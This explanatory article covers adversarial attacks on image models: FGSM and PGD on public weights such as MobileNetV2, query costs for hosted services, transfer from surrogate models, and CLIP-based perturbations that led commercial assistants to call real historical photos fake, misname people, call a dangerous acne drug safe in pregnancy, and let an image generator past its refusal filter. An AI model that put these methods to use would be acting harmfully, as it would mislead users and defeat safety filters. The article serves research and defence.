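# Public pretrained models and commercial face-recognition services as aids to adversarial attack

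## How a downloaded network makes adversarial examples cheap

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that has been deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes a model label it "gibbon", although people still see a panda. Researchers have studied the effect in deep neural networks since about 2014. It worries them because recognition models are now used in systems where errors have consequences, such as face recognition and self-driving cars.

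How hard an attack is depends largely on what the attacker can obtain. Anyone can download trained networks such as Google's MobileNetV2, and any paying customer can get answers from commercial recognition services. Both exist for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons, but both can help an attacker, in different ways and to different degrees. In the simplest case, on which the others build, the attacker has downloaded a full copy of the target network.

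An image-recognition network is a long calculation that turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score for each category on a fixed list. The constants in that calculation are the network's weights, also called parameters. A developer trains the network by adjusting the weights over a large collection of labelled pictures until the right category usually scores highest. Training takes data and computing time that many users lack, so developers often publish the finished weights. The programming library Keras, for instance, offers pretrained networks for prediction, for extracting image features and for fine-tuning (further training on a new task). A program that loads one downloads its weights automatically and stores them on the user's disk.

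A hosted service reveals less than a downloaded network because the owner keeps the model, including its weights, on its own servers. Customers send pictures through a programming interface, or API, and get answers back. Each picture and its answer make up one query, and customers pay per query. One such service is *Amazon Rekognition Image*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS. It detects objects, scenes and faces, extracts text, and searches and compares faces.

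### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The target model is the model that the attacker wants to fool. To keep an altered picture looking like the original, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. The budget has to be stated with its scale, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks use a scale from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1. A budget of 8 on the file's scale is about 0.063 on the scale from -1 to 1. The per-pixel cap is only a rough substitute for whether a person would notice the change. Sliding a whole photograph two pixels to the left exceeds almost any budget but changes nothing a viewer would care about. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, called the best measure of similarity an open question, and the per-pixel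 cap has stayed in use mainly because it is simple to state and enforce.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the usual definitions in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks. Suppose a model f is given a clean picture x, with true label c(x), plus a perturbation δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) equals a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that when the labels include many kinds of dog, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, which counts as a success but is of little use. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the definition of success used.

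*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers by how much they know about the target. White-box attackers have full knowledge of its internals, including its weights. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its weights. Black-box attackers know nothing about the internals but may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Chen and colleagues use "no-box" for attackers who cannot even do that. Publishing a network's weights permanently gives everyone white-box access to that network, because the copies cannot be recalled.

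### MobileNetV2 and the tutorial attack

MobileNetV2 is a useful example because it is small, public and very widely taught. Sandler, Howard and three colleagues at Google described it in *MobileNetV2* (January 2018). They wanted a network that would run on phones and other devices with little memory and slow processors. Much of the reduction in computation comes from splitting the convolution, the standard image-filtering operation, into a step that filters each channel of the image separately and a step that mixes the channels. With MobileNetV2's filter size, this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight or nine. The main version takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, has 3.4 million parameters and needs about 300 million multiplications and additions per picture. Processing one picture took 75 milliseconds on one core of a Google Pixel 1 phone.

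Sandler and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs that serves as the standard test of object recognition. ImageNet's thousand categories range from household objects to more than a hundred breeds of dog. The network put the right label first on 72.0% of the test pictures, which is modest by the standards of 2026. Because it gets more than a quarter of ordinary pictures wrong without any attack, careful researchers count an attack as successful only on pictures that the model got right beforehand.

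*Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow, downloads the network's weights as a small file of about 14.5 MB, roughly the size expected for 3.4 million numbers at four bytes each. TensorFlow's *Module* page for the network offers ImageNet weights for 22 versions of different sizes. The tutorial attacks the standard version, using an eight-line function to compute the perturbation.

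The method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Its formula is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where x is the original picture and J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The symbol ∇J stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: a list with one entry per pixel value, recording how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little.

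The tutorial uses a photograph of a Labrador retriever. The code shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its colour values to run from -1 to 1. With three colour values per pixel, the picture becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. The code passes this list through the network once to get the ordinary prediction, then computes the loss for the label "Labrador retriever". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label, so it rises as the probability falls, from 0.11 at 90% to 4.6 at 1%.

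The next step requires the network's weights. Software for training networks includes a routine called back-propagation, which works backwards from the loss through every layer, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. In training, a developer uses it to find how the loss depends on the weights, then changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the same routine to find how the loss depends on the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Anyone equipped to train or fine-tune a network already has all the software this requires.

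The sign function then discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction. With ε = 0.01, a colour value of 0.200 in the dog's ear becomes 0.210 if its gradient entry is positive. A background value of 0.500 with a negative entry becomes 0.490, even if that entry is a hundred times smaller. Every value moves by the full ε because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and a smaller change would reduce the effect. Finally, the code clips values to between -1 and 1 to keep the picture valid, and passes it through the network again.

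TensorFlow's tutorial tries ε at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. Its pixel scale from -1 to 1 covers the 255 steps of the original file, so these values come to about 1.3, 13 and 19 levels out of 255. The smallest is close to one level, the finest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The tutorial can use a fraction of a level because it never saves the altered picture to such a file, which would round 1.3 to 1. Larger values of ε make the network easier to fool and the noise easier to see.

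One dog picture doesn't show how often the attack works. Other teaching materials are similar. PyTorch has its own tutorial on the same attack, and MathWorks shows FGSM changing a network's answer for a golden retriever to "Saluki", another breed of dog, the kind of untargeted success that Kurakin and colleagues found uninteresting. Their 2016 experiment did measure a rate. They ran FGSM against Inception v3, an earlier and larger ImageNet network with public weights, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. At the smallest budget they tried, 2 levels out of 255, the share of pictures whose top label was correct fell by half. Raising the budget to as much as 32 levels barely lowered it further. Accuracy fell almost to zero only near 128 levels, where the noise had ruined the pictures for people too. A single step therefore takes little computation and often works, but not always.

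### Repeating the step

The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts one gradient for the whole journey. The gradient describes how the loss behaves at the original picture, and once every pixel has moved by 10 or 20 levels the description may be out of date. The obvious repair is to take a smaller step, compute the gradient afresh, and go on. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

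x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t)) )

Here α is the size of one step, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel value more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. For the Labrador, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge after ten steps and stays there. If the sign flips halfway, the pixel's value moves back and ends up inside the range rather than at its edge, which the single-step method does not allow. PGD usually also starts from a random point inside the permitted range, and an attacker may run it several times from different points and keep the best result.

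Kurakin and colleagues had tried an earlier version without the random start. They changed each pixel by one level per round and chose the number of rounds by a rule of thumb, which gives 20 rounds for a budget of 16 levels. This repeated method found finer perturbations than FGSM and fooled the network more often at every budget below 48. They also ran a targeted variant, which pushes the picture towards the label the network rates least likely, so that a dog might be labelled an airplane. It lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Even at small budgets, it made the network mislabel most pictures. They kept their later experiments to 16 levels or fewer, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. By that standard, two of the tutorial's three budgets are small, and the third, 0.15, is slightly above the limit.

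Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is nearly the best attack available to anyone who relies on gradients alone. For five small images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects in ten classes), they started PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better perturbations. This remains a conjecture, and the evidence came from tiny images. Researchers have largely accepted it in practice, however, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its class and as the standard benchmark for defences.

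An attacker who holds a network's weights can still fail. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks on their own adversarial examples, and their CIFAR-10 network still labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest white-box attack in their tests. An ordinary network does far worse, though 46% is still much too low for a product. The published training recipe for MobileNetV2 doesn't include adversarial training, so a network downloaded with the standard weights has no particular resistance.

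### Why tiny changes add up

It is still odd that a change of one level in 255 can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a sum. Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Now change each input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

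ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

The tutorial's model has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is only 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the smallest of the tutorial's budgets, each input moves the score by a hundred-thousandth on average, and together they move it by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. That is enough to lower a score from 1 to -0.5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability falls from 73% to 38%, which changes a fairly confident yes to a no even though the picture looks the same.

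Random noise of the same strength does nearly nothing. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the pushes cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 388, rather than with the number itself, and comes to about 0.004. To reach 1.5 by luck, the noise would have to move every value by almost 4 on a scale that is only 2 wide. A network can therefore handle a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a cleaner-looking one whose changes all push the output in the same direction. Finding such changes takes either the weights or some substitute for them.

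The calculation makes large pictures look more exposed than small ones, but the shift grows with n only if the average weight does not shrink as inputs are added. If the average weight fell in proportion as n grew, the size of the picture would make no difference.

The account is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 was large, but the pictures are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them easily. The researchers also made the bolder claim that modern deep networks inherit this weakness, because designers build them from almost linear parts to make them easier to train. In support, they reported an 87% error rate for a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1. The panda image, which they made with GoogLeNet, another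 ImageNet network, needed a budget of only 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Later measurements count against the bolder claim. Networks of the common type are linear in pieces. Within a small region of possible pictures, the output is exactly a weighted sum, and the weights change at the region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where the borders fall. If the linear account were right, a picture and its FGSM version ought to lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed significantly more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's fundamental assumption. That may be slightly too strong, since a count of borders does not measure how much the weighted sum changes at each one, and many small changes could leave the whole roughly linear. But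 the finding does mean that the 1.5 in the worked example only illustrates how small effects accumulate and is not an estimate of what happens inside MobileNetV2. It also fits the experience with PGD, which would gain little from recomputing the gradient if the gradient never changed.

### The price of a gradient

Both attacks require the target's gradient, which an attacker who has the weights can compute directly. Kurakin and colleagues write that FGSM works "for the cost of one call to back-propagation". One backward pass yields all 150,528 entries of the gradient. It takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary prediction, which is a fraction of a second on a laptop for a network built to run on a phone. Twenty rounds of PGD take twenty backward passes. Because the attacker sends nothing to anyone, no operator has a record of the attempts or can limit their number.

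An outsider without the weights can't run back-propagation, because it needs every layer's internals. The outsider can instead raise one pixel value by a small amount h, read the score, lower it to h below its original value, read the score again, and divide the difference by 2h. The result approximates one entry of the gradient. Chen and colleagues calculated that estimating the whole gradient once for Inception v3, which takes somewhat larger images than MobileNetV2, requires 536,406 evaluations. An image of MobileNetV2's size requires 2 × 150,528, or 301,056.

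According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, image analysis in July 2026 cost $0.0010 per picture for the first million pictures in a month, $0.0008 for the next four million and $0.0006 for the thirty million after that. The table uses these rates to calculate the cost of attacks of different lengths, each on a single picture and within one month.

| Attack on one picture | With the weights | Without them, pixel by pixel | Price of the queries |
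|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient) | 1 backward pass | 301,056 queries | about $301 |
| PGD, 20 rounds | 20 backward passes | 6,021,120 queries | about $4,800 |
| PGD, 100 rounds | 100 backward passes | 30,105,600 queries | about $19,300 |

The last row is plausible, since Chen and colleagues noted that a targeted attack sometimes needs hundreds of rounds. The prices illustrate scale only, because they apply a real service's rate to a different model's input size. They also assume that the service's scores are precise enough to reflect a small change to one of 150,528 pixel values. The method as described would fail against a service that rounds its scores or returns only a label. An attacker who accepted a rougher estimate could halve the cost by changing each value in only one direction.

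A $300 bill would not stop a determined attacker, and the time required and the risk of detection are perhaps larger obstacles. One prediction takes 46 milliseconds in the log of TensorFlow's tutorial. At that speed, 301,056 predictions in a row would take nearly four hours, not counting network delay. The operator would also receive about 300,000 copies of one photograph, each differing from the next in a value or two, all under the name of a paying account.

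The table overstates the advantage of having the weights if it is read as showing what black-box attacks in general require, because an attacker doesn't have to estimate a hosted model's gradient one pixel at a time. Chen and colleagues describe the pixel-by-pixel calculation to explain why they avoid it. Their method updates a small batch of pixel values at a time, starts with the important ones and searches among coarser perturbations first. Suya and colleagues recount that later methods estimate the gradient with far fewer queries, often by slightly changing the whole picture in random patterns. All of these methods still need queries to get information about the model, while someone with a downloaded copy can compute its exact gradient without querying a hosted service.

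That gradient is exact only for the downloaded copy. The altered Labrador is an adversarial example for MobileNetV2 with the weights in that 14.5 MB file. If a product runs the same file unchanged and prepares its pictures in the same way, whatever fools the copy will also fool the product. But most companies do not disclose which models their products run. A hidden model has different weights and often a different design, so its gradient differs too, and the changes to 150,528 values that together fooled MobileNetV2 may not help fool the hidden model. Researchers call it transfer when an example made on one model also fools another, and testing only on the downloaded copy cannot show whether this will happen.

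## When an example made on a public model fools a hidden one

An attacker who cannot obtain the target model can build adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which is another network that the attacker has a complete copy of, including its weights. The surrogate may be an unmodified public network, such as MobileNetV2, or one that the attacker has trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. The attacker uses gradients computed on the surrogate to alter a picture, then submits the altered picture to the target.

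### What counts as transfer

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, define transfer for one picture at a time. Let f_S be the surrogate and f_T the target, x the clean picture and x′ the altered one. An untargeted example transfers if both models change their answers:

f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x) and f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x)

Targeted transfer also requires the target model to assign the same wrong label as the surrogate, so that f_T(x′) = f_S(x′). If MobileNetV2 labels the altered Labrador image a Saluki and a hidden model labels it a beagle, the example has transferred only in the untargeted sense.

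Researchers calculate transfer rates from different totals. A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), started from 1,000 pictures, kept only the altered versions that fooled the source model, and reported what share of those also fooled the target. Other researchers divide by every picture they submitted. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures, 60 of them fool the source model, and 30 of those 60 fool the target. The transfer rate is 50% by the first method and 30% by the second, if the other 40 pictures all fail against the target.

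In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finishes the picture before sending anything to the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, separates such attacks from query attacks, which submit many versions of a picture and learn from the answers. Query attacks are more powerful, according to *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), but transfer attacks cost less and are harder to notice. An attacker can also combine the two. Targets fine-tuned from the same network that the attacker downloaded are a separate case, because the two models share weights as well as behaviour. The results below concern targets that are not known to derive from the surrogate.

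### Why an example should transfer at all

A hidden network has different weights from the surrogate, so it is not obvious why changes computed on the surrogate should fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues thought these changes transfer because they line up with a model's weights. If separately trained models had similar weights, their gradients would point in similar directions.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) downloaded five large public ImageNet networks (three sizes of ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and measured the cosines of the angles between their gradients. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Every cosine between different networks was close to 0, yet adversarial examples still transferred between them.

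A small cosine can still be enough. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed the case in which the target's loss is roughly linear over the distance that the picture moves. To that approximation,

rise in the target's loss ≈ ‖δ‖ × ‖∇J_T‖ × cos θ

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, ‖∇J_T‖ is the length of the target's own gradient, and θ is the angle between the two. A white-box attacker can make the cosine 1. If a surrogate gives a direction with a cosine of 0.05, the perturbation has to be 20 times as long for the same effect. Random noise does far worse: in a picture of MobileNetV2's size, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

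Liu and colleagues found that perturbations averaging less than 2 levels out of 255 (as a root mean square over all the colour values) were enough to fool the network used to compute them, but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, the other networks labelled between 5% and 39% of the altered pictures correctly, depending on the pair of networks, although all five had labelled every clean picture correctly. So most of a transferable perturbation's size is needed only to fool the hidden model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* notes that a black-box attacker therefore has an incentive to use a larger ε.

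Demontis and colleagues identify the steadiness of the surrogate's loss as a third factor, alongside the size of the target's gradient and the angle between the two models' gradients. If the surrogate's loss has many small peaks, the attack may stop at one that no other network shares. Their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported all three factors, but used models much simpler than those in commercial use.

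Another explanation is that different models have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces between pictures at which a model's answer changes. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at every point. The region in which a network still answered correctly had nearly the same outline for all five, and it was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Following VGG-16's gradient therefore led to wrong answers sooner than following the random direction, even for networks whose gradients pointed elsewhere. All three ResNets gave the same first wrong label along that gradient, "orange". VGG-16's region also contained a small hole of wrong answers that the other networks lacked, and an example in that hole would fool only VGG-16.

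The boundary account is persuasive but explains little by itself. Katzir and Elovici prove that an example transfers exactly when the clean and altered pictures also lie on opposite sides of a boundary in the target, which is little more than the definition of transfer. We still need to know why separately trained networks would put their boundaries in similar places. Katzir and Elovici attribute a boundary's position to the training data, the learning algorithm and chance, since training starts from random weights and leaves them nearly unchanged where data are sparse.

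One explanation is that different networks learn to respond to the same features. If two models both rely on the pattern of an eye or a wheel, a perturbation that faintly draws an eye will affect both. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered a random image until several public image encoders matched it to the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible to people, along with fragments of the words, and the commercial model Grok 4.2 produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking when given the image. This is only one demonstration, but shared features would also explain a pattern they point to in earlier research: perturbations that change what a model recognizes in an image transfer consistently, while image perturbations meant to make it break its rules transfer unreliably.

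Other features seem to belong to only one network. In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) compared a surrogate with copies in which they had changed the internal statistics that carry an image's style, such as colour, texture and lighting. As an ordinary attack went on, the loss rose much faster in the original than in the copies, so the attack was increasingly exploiting details that even these copies did not share.

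Similar training is the remaining candidate, and the evidence on it is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. But researchers have seen transfer between models trained on independent datasets since the earliest work on the subject, so identical training data are not necessary. A surrogate that seems more like the target also doesn't always work better. Mao and colleagues tried surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet before fine-tuning, which made them more accurate and presumably more like a commercial model. Against commercial object recognition, this raised targeted success by about two percentage points and lowered untargeted success by about two.

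These explanations are compatible, because similar training could produce shared features, and shared features could produce similar boundaries. However, an attacker cannot use any of them to predict which public network will work best against a particular hidden model.

### Making examples that transfer

Most methods for raising transfer try to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. Liu and colleagues did this with several surrogates at once, called an ensemble. For a targeted attack on k networks, they looked for the altered picture that minimises

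−log( α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k )

where p_i is the probability that network i gives to the attacker's chosen label and the weights α_i add up to 1. A change that exploits a quirk of one network does little for the others, so the sum favours changes that work on all of them.

To test the idea, they treated each of their five networks in turn as hidden and built examples on the other four. Targeted examples built on a single surrogate had produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. With the ensemble, the rate on the hidden network was 46% for ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ensemble's perturbations were larger, at about 30 levels rather than 23, but enlarging the single-surrogate ones had not helped. The rates were lowest for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no similar network in the ensemble, whereas each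 hidden ResNet had two other ResNets in it. An attacker would not know whether a commercial model resembled any network in the ensemble.

Untargeted examples from the ensemble almost always transferred. The hidden network labelled at most 6% of them correctly, even though the perturbations had shrunk to about 17 levels.

Varying the input has a similar purpose and needs only one surrogate. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on an altered copy of the image, such as one randomly resized and padded, shifted, darkened by scaling its pixel values, or blended with a little of another image. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on how one network treats one exact arrangement of pixels.

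Attackers can also make the gradient steadier. With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one, which carries the attack past small peaks. Other methods average gradients at points around the current picture, or look for a region where the loss is high throughout, because a broad plateau should be more likely than a sharp peak to exist in another model. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its attack computes four gradients at each of 20 neighbouring points in each of 10 rounds, or 800 backward passes per picture, compared with one for FGSM. All of this computation takes place on the attacker's machine.

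Finally, the attacker can change what the loss measures. The usual loss uses only the surrogate's final label, which depends on that network's own list of categories. A loss on internal features instead pushes the values in a layer partway through the network away from those the clean picture produced. Liang and Xiao list several such methods, including some that refine a finished adversarial example at an intermediate layer. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks of this type generally need larger budgets to keep their strong performance.

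MobileNetV2 has been used in this research as a hidden model as well as a public one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tested seven recent attacks on 1,000 pictures, allowing changes of up to 16 levels out of 255 and using four ordinary Inception and ResNet networks as surrogates. Depending on the attack and the surrogate, 76% to 98% of the examples fooled MobileNetV2, but only 17% to 63% fooled ViT-B/16, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. Examples made on a convolutional surrogate evidently transfer better to a convolutional target. The most resistant adversarially trained network was fooled by 8% to 57% of the examples. However, every "hidden" model in these tests was another public research network trained on the same collection of photographs.

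### Commercial services from 2016 to 2022

Commercial services are a harder test, since outsiders know neither their models nor their training data. Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to fool Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling. They submitted 100 clean photographs, which the service labelled acceptably, and then 400 altered versions, 200 made using VGG-16 alone and 200 using an ensemble of four networks.

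Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai. Of the targeted ones, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble led it to return labels unrelated to the real subject. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, produced labels close to the chosen subject. In one success, Clarifai labelled a picture of rosehips altered towards "stupa", a kind of Buddhist monument, as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged by eye whether an answer was close enough. The perturbations were large, as in their laboratory tests. The results showed that examples could transfer to an unknown commercial system, but gave only a rough idea of how often this would happen.

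Mao and colleagues measured this transfer much more systematically. They attacked image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu on two tasks, recognising objects in ten ImageNet categories and classifying faces as male or female. They varied the surrogate's design, depth and training, along with the attack algorithm, to give 180 settings. Applying each setting to 200 seed images produced 36,000 adversarial examples per task.

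A service may return several labels for one photograph, such as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball" for a picture of a baseball. To score the replies, the team listed the acceptable labels for each category and ignored any label below a confidence threshold. An example counted as misclassified if no acceptable label for the real subject remained, and as matched if the surrogate's wrong label appeared. An example could meet either criterion without the other. The table gives the averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates, roughly what an attacker choosing a setting at random could have expected.

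| Service | Object misclassified | Object matched to the surrogate's wrong label | Female face called male | Male face called female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These are poor results for an attacker. They may slightly overstate the attack's success, because the researchers divided by all the pictures they sent, including any that a service would have got wrong unaltered. The researchers also warn against using the figures to rank the companies, since the thresholds and the choice of categories affect the results.

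Several laboratory findings did not hold on the real services. Su and colleagues had earlier compared 18 networks and found that examples made on VGG networks transferred well to all the others, while examples made on other designs mostly fooled networks of the same family. Against the four services, no architecture was consistently the best surrogate. Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple surrogates, but here depth had no consistent effect. Among the VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat the versions with 11, 13 and 19 layers by almost eight percentage points, while on object recognition the three ResNets performed about equally. Increasing the surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer, measured by the gap between its raw scores, did not reliably help either.

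Untargeted attacks were still easier than targeted ones on most of the services, and FGSM still transferred better than PGD. On object recognition, FGSM's misclassification rate was seven percentage points higher, which makes sense if PGD's extra steps mostly exploit the surrogate's peculiarities. The best indicator of untargeted success was the overall size of the perturbation across all pixels. The largest change to any single pixel, which ε limits, was a much weaker indicator.

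A further experiment by Mao and colleagues makes the untargeted rates harder to interpret. Without using gradients, they generated random patterns that moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 (about 25 levels out of 255, if their scale ran from 0 to 1) and kept the first that fooled a local surrogate. The resulting pictures fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%, all well above the averages in the table. Some untargeted success against these services may therefore have come from heavy noise, with the surrogate acting only as a filter. But noise is a poor explanation for targeted success. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary random noise to their pictures, none of their five networks gave the chosen label.

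### Public CLIP encoders against the models of 2026

The services of 2022 picked labels from a list. Vision-language models, the kind behind current AI assistants, answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences, so an attacker has no fixed set of labels to target. Public models called CLIP, first released by OpenAI in 2021, provide other targets. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Training on captioned pictures places each picture's embedding close to that of its caption, so an attacker can use any photograph or phrase as a target.

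Zhang and colleagues used several public CLIP image encoders as surrogates. They chose a source image, which people would see, and a target image or phrase, which the model was to perceive instead. They then looked for the altered picture x that maximises

cos(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + cos(f₂(x), f₂(t)) + … + cos(f_k(x), f_k(t))

with every colour value within ε of the source. Here f_i(x) is the embedding of the altered picture in encoder i, f_i(t) is the embedding of the target, and the cosine measures how closely they point the same way. For illustration, suppose that embeddings had two numbers, with the source at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1), so that their cosine is 0. If the altered picture moves to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine is 0.8 with the target and 0.6 with the source, and the encoder now represents it as more like the target.

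The researchers used ordinary PGD, running it for 15,000 rounds with randomly varied inputs. In most tests ε was 8/255, half the limit in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. A colour value of 120 in the original file could therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. They chose not to invent a better attack because they wanted to show what an attacker could do with long-known methods. They did not know the commercial models' weights or designs.

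One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and Japan's surrender in 1945. The researchers altered each photograph to match the phrase "fake news" and asked six models, five times each, whether the event was real. An attack succeeded if the model called the event fake.

The identity test used photographs of ten celebrities, including Beyoncé, Donald Trump, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. Each photograph was altered to be mistaken for each of the other nine people, which gave 90 pairs, and the models were asked who was in the picture. An attack was a targeted success if the model named the chosen other person, and an untargeted success if it failed to name the real one. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

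| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Celebrity identified as the chosen other person | Real celebrity not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | left out | left out |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | left out | left out |
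| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The test on historical photographs proves less than the other one. Each percentage rests on 40 answers about eight pictures, and the published results include no rate for the unaltered photographs. A model might also call an altered picture fake because it detects the noise. The researchers note that the perturbations are sometimes visible, and that models asked to compare an altered picture with its original could identify the altered one by its noise. GPT 5.4 said the moon landing image appeared altered or synthetic, and the file had been altered, although the landing was real. Testing photographs with equally strong noise aimed at an unrelated phrase would show how much of the effect came from the words "fake news".

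Targeted identity success is much better evidence of transfer than untargeted success. Noise might stop a model from recognising Beyoncé, but it would be unlikely to make the model name Jackie Chan whenever the attacker had chosen him. Even at the lowest targeted rate, 22.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 of the 90 pairs worked as intended. The untargeted rates are higher partly because their criterion is easier to meet.

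GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not in the identity test, but the attack worked on both in a separate trial. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it matched a picture of Elon Musk. When asked who was in the article, both models named Musk in every attempt, although the text named Ahn. Of the models tested, only Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly.

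Success depended heavily on how far each pixel value could be changed. At 4 levels out of 255, targeted identity success was close to zero for every model, and at 16 it was substantially higher than at 8. Pictures with prominent text were also harder to use. To make a package of a dangerous acne drug pass for a prenatal supplement, the researchers needed 32 levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised the drug. The other five models each called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. When the researchers altered the photograph in a news article but not the text, the attack failed against every model.

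Content filters were also vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to generate new pictures from unaltered photographs of ten public figures. After the researchers altered the photographs towards computer-generated faces, it accepted 86 of 100 requests. In a manual check of 15% of the results, most showed the real public figure exactly.

Success rates are much higher than in 2022, but the studies do not show that commercial models have become easier to fool. The newer attack uses several encoders, thousands of rounds and varied inputs, while the older study's averages include many weak settings, and the tasks differ. CLIP may also be a better surrogate for today's assistants than an ImageNet classifier was for the labelling services of 2022. Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to work on any model whose representation of images is close enough to CLIP's. Their percentages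 apply to the versions they tested, which were released between April 2025 and April 2026.

### Can an attacker rely on transfer?

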